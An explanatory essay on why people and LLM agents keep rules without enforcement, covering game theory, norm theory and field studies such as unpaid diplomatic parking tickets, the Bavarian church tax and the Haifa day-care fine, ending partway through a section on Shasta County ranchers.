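# Why agents obey rules without enforcement: reciprocity, reputation, belonging and respect for rules, in people and in AI agents

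## What it means to obey a rule without enforcement

Most people keep most rules most of the time, including many that no police officer, court or inspector is likely to enforce. A rule here means any statement of what people must or must not do, whether it is written in a statute or is only a custom. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked why people keep rules when they would gain by breaking them, and economists, psychologists and anthropologists have since taken up the question. It now also applies to LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. Companies deploy these agents, which trade and negotiate with people and with each other.

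Returning lost property is an everyday example of obeying a rule without enforcement. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at public and private institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries, then recorded whether the person who took each wallet contacted its owner. Recipients could easily have kept the cash, but in virtually all the countries they returned wallets more often when there was more money inside, which professional economists had failed to predict. The presence of witnesses or security cameras made no difference. On average, 40 per cent of recipients reported a wallet with no money in it and 51 per cent reported one with some, according to Scientific American. In three countries the researchers raised the sum to $94.14, and the rate rose to 72 per cent.

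Someone who cared only about personal gain would keep the money, and a larger sum would give them more reason to keep it. So these people had some other motive, which could have been sympathy for the owner, discomfort at feeling like a thief, or a vague worry that word would get round the office. The phrase "without enforcement" tends to hide the differences between these explanations, because people use it for situations that have little in common.

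### Five situations

During a match at the 2014 World Cup, the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez bit an Italian defender, Giorgio Chiellini, on the shoulder. Ellickson's *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist* describes the response. Brazilian prosecutors brought no case, Chiellini did not sue, and as far as Ellickson could find, no opponent took revenge on the pitch over the next two years. But FIFA, the private association that runs the tournament, banned Suárez from football for four months and from Uruguay's next nine matches, and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. A lawyer who looked only at the courts would miss this enforcement.

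Ellickson argues against "legal centralism", the assumption that state law is the main restraint on people. He traces it to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that without a state people would live in a war of every man against every man. Ellickson sorts restraints by who applies them: the actor's own conscience, the person wronged, unorganised groups of people who gossip about or shun the offender, organisations, and governments. His scheme is a useful start, but a body like FIFA, with its written code and its power to fine and expel, is more like a court than a disapproving neighbour. "Central enforcement" here therefore covers penalties from any such authority, whether a state, a court or the operator of an online platform. Without central enforcement, at least five situations remain.

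| Situation | What can still happen to the rule-breaker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Peer sanctions | Other members of the group scold, shun or exclude them | A rancher lets cattle stray and the neighbours stop helping |
| A partner who can leave | The person they wronged stops cooperating; nobody else reacts | A supplier ships bad goods and loses that customer |
| Reputation only | Strangers hear about it and refuse to deal with them later | A seller collects bad reviews |
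| Expectations only | Nothing, although other people expected better | A tourist leaves a café without tipping and flies home |
| The rule alone | Nothing, and nobody sees the breach or suffers from it | A pedestrian crosses an empty street on red at night |

The table is ordered roughly by how many outside reasons agents have to obey, with the fewest at the bottom. The order is only rough because, for example, a ruined reputation can do far more harm than the loss of one partner. The distinctions still matter when weighing evidence. A village that has no police but shuns thieves is good evidence that people can manage without a state, but not that the villagers would leave each other's property alone if nobody minded theft.

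Real cases often fit several rungs at once. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed crossings in Strasbourg and Nagoya and found that French pedestrians crossed against the light 41.9 per cent of the time and Japanese pedestrians 2.1 per cent. Pedestrians may wait because traffic is dangerous or because others are watching, and the behaviour of other pedestrians strongly influenced the decision to cross. The researchers attributed the Japanese figure partly to conformism and partly to greater respect for rules. Observation on a busy street cannot easily separate those two, which is one reason so much of the research uses artificial games.

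### The prisoner's dilemma

*Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order* (Gächter, 2014) treats obedience to law as a problem of cooperation, because everyone gains if people generally obey, but each person may gain more by disobeying. In one example, two farmers promise to respect each other's property, and no third party enforces the promise. If both keep it, both can plant and live comfortably. But either could let the other do the work and then steal the harvest. If both expect this, neither plants much and both end up poor, though less badly off than a farmer who loses a whole season's crop.

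This is the prisoner's dilemma. To cooperate is to bear a cost that benefits others, and to defect is to decline to bear it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests for AI agents, use these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **I defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The highest payoff, 3, is the temptation to defect on someone who cooperates. Mutual cooperation gives 2 and mutual defection 1, and the exploited cooperator gets 0. Suppose the other player cooperates. Then defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Suppose the other player defects. Then defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defection does better in both cases, so a player does not even need to guess what the other will do. The same point follows from writing the payoff as a sum:

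my payoff = 1 − (1 if I cooperate) + (2 if the other cooperates)

My choice appears only in the middle term, so cooperating always lowers my payoff by 1. The 2 units my cooperation creates all go to the other player. If both players reason this way, neither cooperates, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. It need not be good for any player, as mutual defection shows. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

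The argument holds, but it assumes that the players meet only once, that nobody else learns what they did, and that the numbers include everything the players care about. A farmer who would feel very guilty after stealing is therefore playing a different game, even if the harvests are the same size. Most explanations of unenforced obedience drop one of these assumptions. For instance, if the farmers are likely enough to meet again, the threat of losing future cooperation can keep both of them from stealing.

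### The public goods game

Researchers use the public goods game to study situations that involve many people, such as paying taxes or leaving fish in a shared lake. In the version Gächter describes, four people receive 20 tokens each and decide separately how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total, often by 1.6, and divides the result equally among all four, whatever each person put in.

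Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, and the contributor gets back a quarter of that, or 0.4. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the group as a whole gains 0.6.

| Who contributes all 20 tokens | A contributor ends with | A non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – |
| Three of the four | 24 | 44 |
| One of the four | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody | – | 20 |

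In a social dilemma, each agent does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates. The dilemma is harder to escape in a group than between two players. A farmer who has been robbed can steal from the thief in return, but a member of a group of four who stops contributing in response to a free rider also hurts the two loyal contributors. According to Gächter, stable cooperation is hard to achieve in large groups because members can't direct their response at the free rider alone.

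He also argues, in a point relevant to Hobbes, that penalties cannot fully explain why people cooperate, even in modern states with police and courts. Legal enforcement breaks down when large groups decide that respecting the law is not in their interest, as happens in failed states, so a working system of enforcement is itself an example of successful cooperation.

### Conventions, norms and sanctions

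Many rules pose no dilemma. Once everyone else drives on the left, driving on the left is the safest thing to do. Such a rule is a convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) defines as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game, where the players mainly want their actions to fit together. Nobody has to punish a person for abandoning the local sign language, because that person can no longer talk to anyone.

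Social norms are more demanding, since following one is almost never in a person's immediate interest. An unwatched passenger saves money by not paying the fare, even if all the other passengers pay. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people follow a norm when they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they should follow it too, and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). How many others are enough varies from person to person. Because people's preference for following a norm depends on these beliefs, someone who is honest in an honest town may stop being so after a large band of thieves moves in.

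Bicchieri argues that expectations of this kind change the game. On a scale from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), a player who accepts a norm of cooperation now ranks mutual cooperation 3 and mutual defection 2, while defecting on a cooperator drops to 1 and being exploited stays at 0. Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation (3 against 1), but defection is still the best reply to defection (2 against 0). The new game therefore has two equilibria, so a norm makes cooperation stable without guaranteeing it. The account does not explain how a group reaches the cooperative one.

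A norm can exist even where hardly anyone visibly follows it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving Ik hunters in Uganda went out alone so that nobody could oblige them to share a kill. They would have had no need to do this if the norm of sharing had lapsed.

Sanctions are penalties for breaking a rule, and peer sanctions are those imposed by other members of the group, from a cold look to exclusion. Scholars disagree about how closely norms depend on them. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate or forbidden, with social sanctions and pressure maintaining the resulting behaviour. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms cites anthropologists who found norms with no sanctions attached, and adds that people often conform when they are anonymous and almost certain not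 to be caught. It also raises a problem with treating a partner's withdrawal as a sanction. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players punish defection by defecting, so an onlooker who sees one player defect cannot tell whether it is an offence or a punishment. That is a good reason to treat peer sanctions separately from a partner's ability to leave.

### Four motives

The ladder describes situations. What goes on inside the person is a separate matter, and for that Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, offer a framework that they call CRISP. It treats conformity with a rule (C) as a function of four motives:

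C = f(R, I, S, P)

R stands for intrinsic respect for rules, a sense that one ought to follow a rule because it is the rule. I stands for extrinsic incentives, which include fines, the burden of compliance, informal penalties and effects on reputation. S stands for social expectations, which, as in Bicchieri's account, consist of beliefs about what others do and beliefs about what they approve of. P stands for social preferences, or concern for the people whom breaking the rule would harm.

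To isolate some of these motives, Gächter and colleagues use a task that gives people few outside reasons to obey. A participant, alone and anonymous at a computer, moves a circle across the screen past a red traffic light. The participant starts with 20 money units, worth one dollar in total, and loses one unit every second. The light takes 12 seconds to turn green. Participants learn from the instructions that the rule is to wait for green and that the fastest route earns the most. In the basic version, jumping the light brings no penalty and harms nobody. Participants therefore earn more by breaking the rule, and concern for others gives them no reason to follow it.

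Even people who are alone can still have expectations about what others would do or think in their place. Gächter and colleagues therefore attribute obedience to respect for rules only when it persists whatever a participant believes about others. People who obey in this way are unconditional followers, while conditional followers keep a rule only if enough others do so or approve of doing so.

Bicchieri suggests that people learn norms in small groups whose members watch one another and retaliate, then follow those norms by default in new encounters until the burden becomes plainly excessive. If that is right, a person who waits at a red light on an empty street may be acting from a habit that past sanctions formed, even though they face no sanction now.

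The main explanations of why people obey rules without enforcement emphasize different causes. One school holds that people obey because of penalties, including penalties they merely fear. Theorists of repeated games think people cooperate because they will meet again and could lose future dealings if they don't. Others stress reputation, because strangers will hear how a person behaved and treat them accordingly. A fourth view emphasizes the group, whose members punish rule-breakers and make belonging worth complying for. Some legal theorists see law chiefly as a shared signal that lets a community coordinate its expectations and disapproval. Still others think many people simply respect rules as rules.

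These explanations were developed for people, who remember slights, fear exclusion and usually keep one name for life. An LLM agent with no record of past encounters cannot retaliate for a betrayal, and one that can return under a new name has little reputation to protect. Tewolde and colleagues therefore look for arrangements that make cooperation in the interest of even purely selfish agents. They worry that training or instructing agents to be considerate works only if developers and users choose to do it. An agent that respected rules as such would not need these arrangements, but whether any existing agent does so is a question for experiments.

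## The view that penalties do the work

The most familiar explanation of why people keep rules is that somebody will make them suffer if they don't. Thomas Hobbes gave it its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". The parties to such a bargain are in the same position as the two farmers, except that one of them often has to perform first and then has no hold over the other. Hobbes's remedy was a common power over both parties, strong enough to compel them to perform. (He assumed that it had to stand above them, although many users of shared pastures and fisheries police themselves.)

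Such a power need not punish often, because few people test a credible threat. A country with few prosecutions may therefore be one where penalties work very well, and the fact that the police are rarely around is weak evidence against Hobbes. He also knew that some people keep their word without fear, because they take pride in appearing not to need to break it, but he thought this generosity "too rarely found to be presumed on". He meant that a society can't rely on such people, which leaves open how rare they are.

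### Becker's calculation

The economist Gary Becker turned the threat into arithmetic in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version of his theory, a person breaks a rule when

gain from breaking it > p × F

where p is the probability of getting caught and F is the penalty. The product p × F is the expected penalty, the average cost of an offence to someone who commits it many times.

Suppose a tram passenger can save a €3 fare by riding without a ticket, and the fine is €60. If inspectors check one ride in forty, the expected penalty is €1.50, so riding without a ticket is cheaper. If they check one ride in ten, the expected penalty is €6, so buying a ticket is cheaper. The passenger switches to buying a ticket once inspectors check more than one ride in twenty (3/60).

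The operator could also keep inspecting one ride in forty and raise the fine to €240. The expected penalty would again be €6, with a quarter as many inspections. In theory, the two policies deter equally well if passengers are indifferent to risk. But according to *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, a chapter of the book *Can the Public Be Trusted?*, scholars commonly argue that people respond much more to the probability of detection than to the severity of the punishment. The chapter cites Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues, who found that frequent inspections with low fines worked better than an economically equivalent policy. Giving detection more weight refines Becker's formula but doesn't change its central implication that people who face no expected penalty will break any rule they would gain by breaking.

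### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

Researchers can rarely test that implication, because a society that cares little about a rule usually enforces it weakly too. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York made a test possible. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied the city's parking records for officials from 149 countries, who did similar jobs and mostly worked in the same part of Manhattan. The city could ticket their cars, but until late 2002 diplomatic immunity protected them from any penalty for not paying. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002 they accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, with fines totalling over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, typically across a driveway or business entrance, and 7 per cent of the violations were in front of fire hydrants.

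In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to take the diplomatic plates off vehicles with three or more unpaid violations. The city first penalized 30 countries as a warning to the others. Unpaid violations then fell by about 98 per cent.

| Unpaid violations per diplomat per year | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
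| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway, Sweden, Canada | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Kuwait's first figure comes to about one ticket per diplomat per working day. Violations had already dropped after the September 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, although the penalties had not changed. But the fall in late 2002 was far steeper and came just as the city began removing plates, and it is hard to think of another cause.

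The figures from before enforcement are harder to explain with Becker's theory. With no penalty to fear, diplomats from every country should have parked wherever it suited them. Fisman and Miguel found instead that violations rose with a country's score on a standard index of corruption. Having Norway's score rather than Nigeria's went with about 80 per cent fewer violations, after they allowed for the size of the mission. National income did not explain the pattern, which also held for violations late at night and well away from the UN, when diplomats were less likely to be parking for work. Still, the index is only a loose guide to violations. The raw correlation was just 0.18, and Kuwait, the worst offender, did not rank badly for corruption.

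Immunity also protected diplomats only from the city's penalties. A Norwegian diplomat with 200 unpaid tickets might still have had to explain them to the foreign ministry in Oslo, and we cannot tell from parking records whether fear of having to do so led any diplomats to park legally.

### Montreal without police

Montreal provided a cruder test, with much higher stakes, when its police and firefighters went on strike on 7 October 1969. Time magazine reported that the 8 a.m. police shift went to an arena to argue about tactics instead of going on patrol. The first bank robbery had taken place by 11.20 a.m., and shops were closing by noon. Early in the evening, taxi drivers led a crowd of several hundred to storm the garage of Murray Hill, a limousine company with the exclusive right to serve the airport. At the garage, rioters overturned buses and set them on fire. According to The Canadian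 Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)*, one police officer died and about 30 people were injured in some 16 hours. The damage came to about $2 million, and the army had to restore order.

The Montreal police strike fits Hobbes's view closely, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Montreal was already going through a long period of unrest, with terrorist bombings and bank robberies. The taxi drivers also had a particular enemy, and a newspaper report two days later, Press' *Police Strike in Montreal* (1969), described them as taking advantage of the unpoliced streets to revive an old dispute. The crowd numbered in the hundreds in a city of more than a million people, most of whom seem to have stayed out of it. Still, a few hundred people were enough to make the city ungovernable for a night, which supports Hobbes however well everyone else would have behaved.

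### Taxes and the real chance of getting caught

Critics of the penalty view often object that expected penalties are too small to explain the obedience they are supposed to produce. Tax is the standard case. A taxpayer who evades €1 of tax and gets caught must pay the euro plus a penalty, so evasion pays whenever

p × (1 + penalty rate) < 1

Suppose the authorities audit 2 per cent of returns and charge a penalty equal to the tax evaded. Someone who evades €1 then has a 2 per cent chance of owing €2, the tax plus the penalty, so the expected cost is 4 cents. Honesty would cost less on average only if the authorities audited more than half of all returns. Yet compliance is high in modern tax systems, despite very low audit rates and modest penalties. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) call this the compliance puzzle in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*. People may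 comply because they overestimate audit rates and fines, as surveys suggest they do, or because they feel guilt or duty. The audit rate may also be the wrong probability to use in this calculation.

A Danish experiment strongly supports that last answer. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them, and the following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Evasion was close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, reports to the authorities, and substantial on income that only the taxpayer reports, such as a self-employed plumber's earnings. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that only they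 reported, but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

An employee who understates a salary gets caught almost automatically, because the figure on the return doesn't match the employer's. For that income p is close to 1, even if human auditors look at very few returns. Most income in Denmark is of this kind, so overall evasion was modest, and the Danes in the sample were largely unable to cheat. This is a good reply to the objection about small penalties, and it applies beyond tax. Before concluding that people obey without enforcement, one has to count the checks they face that don't look like policing.

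The Danish results cannot settle what people do when there is no risk at all, since even a self-employed plumber might face an audit.

### A tax that nobody enforced

Dwenger and colleagues found a tax with no such risk in Bavaria, where members of the Protestant church owe a local church tax of €5 to €100 a year, depending on their income. The tax is compulsory by law. The church is allowed to check payments against the state's income tax records, which would expose every evader, but it had never done so. It also welcomes overpayments as donations. Dwenger and colleagues linked the church's records to the state's to compare each person's payment with the amount owed.

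Among people who received the church's usual letter, 20.9 per cent paid at least what they owed. The other 79.1 per cent paid less, and 91.9 per cent of those paid nothing. Of the people who paid at least what they owed, slightly more than half paid the exact amount, and the rest paid on average 47 per cent more than they owed.

Few of these people can have been paying because fellow worshippers would notice. Fewer than 9 per cent of eligible members attended services in the parishes, according to *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a research summary from the policy-experiment network J-PAL, and the church kept individual payments private. Members might still have wrongly feared an audit. To test this, the researchers had the church tell some members that it would not check. The announcement made little difference. The researchers estimated that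 correcting everyone's beliefs would change the average share of tax unpaid by less than one percentage point. An imagined risk of punishment, which the penalty view can usually use to explain surprising obedience, therefore does not explain these payments.

Among the minority who paid, payments clustered sharply on the exact amount due, and there tended to be gaps on either side. If people had paid only out of generosity towards the parish, payments should have spread smoothly around that amount. If they had paid to avoid the guilt of evading, there should have been a gap just below it and a cluster at or above it. Dwenger and colleagues take the pattern as evidence of a felt duty to comply with the law, alongside the generosity of those who gave more. But part of the cluster may reflect convenience, because the tax has only a handful of fixed amounts and anyone who decides to pay will naturally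 pick one.

The church also sent letters to randomly chosen members announcing a 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance of an audit. Compared with the letter that ruled out checks, these letters cut the odds that people would evade, rather than pay exactly what they owed, by about 24 per cent. The people who responded had evaded the year before, while those who had already paid in full did not significantly change what they gave. A 50 per cent chance of an audit had about the same effect as a 10 per cent chance, which does not fit Becker's arithmetic. But when the church threatened to audit half of those who paid €10 or less and nobody who paid more, many people responded by paying slightly more than €10.

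These results suggest that most people will ignore a legal obligation if they know that nobody enforces it. Dwenger and colleagues judge the standard economic model to be 70 to 80 per cent correct in this setting. That may be slightly too high, because a shorter, clearer letter with no threat in it cut the odds of evading by about 29 per cent compared with the usual letter. Some of the apparent evaders had perhaps not understood what they owed. The sums were also small, and the money mostly stayed in the payer's own parish, so we cannot assume that a fifth of people would pay a full income tax if nobody enforced it.

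### When a fine makes things worse

Penalties can also backfire. The best-known example comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted the parents who collected their children late over 20 weeks in 1998. The contract set closing time at 4 p.m. but didn't mention lateness, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents were late. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

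| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never did | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Ten centres is a small sample, but *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with ten centres and records for each family, and lateness rose again. This time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had already often been late.

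According to the popular explanation, parents had seen the extra care as a favour and felt they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's patience. Once there was a fine, they believed they were buying that care, for roughly the cost of half an hour's babysitting. They still regarded it as a service for sale after the fine was removed.

Defenders of the penalty view can reply that the fine was too low, but that doesn't explain why lateness doubled, since a low fine should at worst have no effect. For comparison, the fine in Israel at the time was 75 shekels for illegal parking and 1,000 for driving through a red light. Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough charge would reduce lateness. In the traffic-light task described earlier, a weak punishment also had only a small effect on obedience.

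A better reply is that the fine lowered the penalty parents expected. Before it, parents didn't know what a manager would do about repeated lateness, and she might have excluded the child. Suppose a parent put the chance of exclusion at 1 per cent for each late arrival, and the loss at 1,400 shekels, a month's fee. The expected penalty was then 14 shekels. Once the fine convinced the parent that nothing worse would follow, being late cost only 10. Gneezy and Rustichini set out a formal model of this kind, in which parents are entirely selfish and learn from the fine that the manager is mild. The model also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, because parents remembered what they had learned about her.

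Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell from their evidence which of the two explanations was right. The second is simpler, since it requires no change in anyone's values and accounts for all three periods. On either explanation, the size of a penalty alone doesn't predict its effect, because people also draw conclusions from the decision to impose it. Similarly, when the church offered a small chance of a cash prize or of public thanks in a newspaper to people who paid the Bavarian church tax, previous evaders paid even less, possibly because the offer made a compulsory tax look voluntary. The threat of audits did not have this effect. In the published version of their paper, Dwenger and colleagues (2016) report no sign that outside incentives crowded out people's own motives for paying. A fine therefore doesn't always weaken a sense of duty, and it may be more likely to do so where, as in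 Haifa, nobody had spelled out the obligation beforehand.

### The obedience that penalties do not explain

Hobbes thought that people who keep their word without fear were too rare to count on. One church member in five is a small minority, and a treasurer who relied on them would collect little, but it is far more than we would predict from expected penalties. They were also largely the same people each year. Dwenger and colleagues found that people's behavior in the previous year best predicted whether they would evade, pay exactly what they owed or give extra. Income, age and family circumstances added little to the prediction.

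Differences between groups are just as hard to explain by penalties. Diplomats in New York had the same immunity and parked on the same streets, but behaved very differently depending on where they came from. When the city began to take away their plates, violations fell sharply among diplomats from almost every country, but the proportional link between corruption at home and violations in New York stayed about as strong. While immunity lasted, diplomats committed more violations the longer they had been in the city, and the increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries. Fisman and Miguel interpret this as diplomats partly adopting the norm of a place without enforcement. The habits those diplomats brought from home restrained them at first, then weakened as they learned that people who broke the rules went unpunished, or perhaps as they noticed how their colleagues parked.

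## The view that people obey because they will meet again

The party that performs second in one of Hobbes's bargains has a reason to keep its word if the two will need each other again. David Hume made this point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) with the example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. If neither trusts the other, neither helps, and both lose their harvests. But Hume thought people learn to help even those they feel no kindness for, because they foresee that the person they help will return the favour "in expectation of another of the same kind".

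In direct reciprocity, I help you because you have helped me or because you will help me later. The biologist Robert Trivers worked out how this could evolve in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). Suppose a drowning man has a 1 in 2 chance of dying if nobody helps. If someone jumps in, there is a 1 in 20 chance that both drown, and otherwise both survive. A rescuer who never needs help gains nothing from the risk. But if the two later swap places, each has faced two risks of 1 in 20, or about 1 in 10 in total, instead of a single risk of 1 in 2.

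Someone who accepts a rescue but never attempts one does better still. Trivers therefore argued that natural selection favours helpers only if they withhold help from cheats, which is easiest in species whose members live long, stay in one place and depend on one another. He suggested that human friendship, gratitude, guilt and moral anger evolved partly to manage such exchanges. If he was right, people may deal fairly with a neighbour out of feeling rather than calculation, and repeated dealings may still explain why they have that feeling.

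### How likely another meeting has to be

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how likely two players must be to meet again for cooperation to last. In each round, a player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T = 3. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R = 2, and if both defect, each gets the punishment, P = 1. After each round, the same two players meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

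A player who always cooperates can expect a total of

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δT + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5

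| Chance of another round (δ) | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 |

A stronger temptation to defect requires a higher δ. If T were 5, δ would have to be at least 0.75. Impatience has the same effect as uncertainty, because someone who values the next round's payoff half as much as this round's behaves like someone with an even chance of never reaching the next round. The threat is also credible, because once both players have switched to defecting, neither gains by going back to cooperation alone.

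A more general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If players are patient enough, any pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than they could secure alone can be an equilibrium. In this game a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Two players could cooperate in every round, but they could also settle into a pattern in which one always cooperates and the other defects every third round. The first then averages 1.33 and the second 2.33. The exploited player accepts this because refusing would lead to permanent defection, which would average only 1.

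Permanent defection by everyone also remains an equilibrium, however high δ is, because nobody gains by cooperating with people who will always defect. Experiments are consistent with this. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had students play many repeated games, each ending after a random number of rounds. Cooperation declined with experience when δ was too low to support it, but it did not always take hold when δ was high enough.

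Cooperation also breaks down, in theory, if the players know which round is the last. If they know there will be ten rounds, both defect in the tenth, because there are no later rounds for their choice to affect. Nothing they do in the ninth can then change what happens in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players don't reason this far, or don't expect each other to. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had students play 25 games of ten rounds each. Most learned to cooperate until shortly before the end, and with more experience they began to defect earlier.

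### Axelrod's tournaments

The folk theorem leaves open which strategy a sensible player should choose. To find out, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists around 1980 to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen and added one that moved at random. Each program played all the others and a copy of itself in games of 200 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points per round.

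Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. It averaged 504 points a game, while two programs that always cooperated would have scored 600 each. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, in which each game ended at random so that nobody could plan for a last move. Tit-for-tat won again in a field of 62 entries from six countries, even though the entrants could design programs to beat it.

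Axelrod thought tit-for-tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and is easy for other players to understand. In the first tournament, the eight programs that were never first to defect took the top eight places. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in any single game, since it defects only after the opponent has. It won on total points because it scored well by cooperating with many partners, while aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

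The result depended partly on which other programs competed. Axelrod calculated that a program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, where other programs exploited its slowness to retaliate and it finished 24th.

Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton then asked how reciprocity could start among defectors. A lone tit-for-tat player loses a little to every defector it meets. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981) they showed that a small cluster can do better. With the payoffs used above and δ at 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each from a game, two defectors earn 10 each, and a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector earns 9. Members of the cluster therefore do better than the surrounding defectors if more than one in eleven of their games is with another member.

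### What happens after a mistake

Axelrod's programs never made a move by accident, but people forget promises and leave gates open. In the table, player A defects by accident in round 1. Each pair of letters shows A's move and then B's (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Both play win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

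After one slip, two tit-for-tat players punish each other in turn until another slip changes the pattern. If slips are rare but keep happening, the players average 1.5 a round in the long run, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated this problem in *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992). Tit-for-tat got cooperation started, but generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections at random, then replaced it. If a player forgives a share q of defections, a partner who always defects gets 3 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2q. To keep this below the 2 from mutual cooperation, q must be less than one half.

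A year later they proposed a different rule, win-stay, lose-shift. A player repeats the last move after a payoff of 3 or 2 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. As the table shows, two such players return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection. The rule usually did better than tit-for-tat in their simulations, partly because it keeps defecting against players who never retaliate. But it does badly against a player who always defects, because it cooperates every second round. The defector then alternates between 3 and 1 and averages 2, as much as a cooperating partner would earn.

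### Stray cattle in Shasta County

Neighbouring ranchers play something like this game for decades. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) studied how they deal with stray cattle in rural Shasta County, in northern California. He did 73 interviews, mostly in the summer of 1982, including 28 with landowners. These included ranchers, a few farmers and the owners of "ranchettes", small plots that had attracted retirees and city people. He did not choose them at random, and he thought cooperative people were probably over-represented.

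The county suited Ellickson's purpose because its law varied from place to place. In "closed range", cattle owners must pay for any property damage by their straying animals. In "open range", which covers most of the county, they generally owe nothing unless the animals broke through a proper fence or the owners drove them onto the land deliberately. The economist Ronald Coase had used the example of a rancher and a farmer to argue that, if bargaining cost nothing, the two would use their land the same way under either rule, because they would bargain from their legal rights to a deal. Ellickson also found that the rule did not affect how people used their land, but this was because neighbours ignored it.

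Nearly everyone thought that owners were responsible for their animals, in open range as much as in closed. They also thought a good neighbour should put up with small losses. Like generous tit-for-tat, this tolerance keeps one broken fence from starting a feud. Someone who finds a stray cow telephones the owner, who apologises, thanks them and comes to fetch it. If fetching it is inconvenient, the cow may stay for months and eat up to $100 worth of feed, and ranchers virtually never ask to be paid for it.

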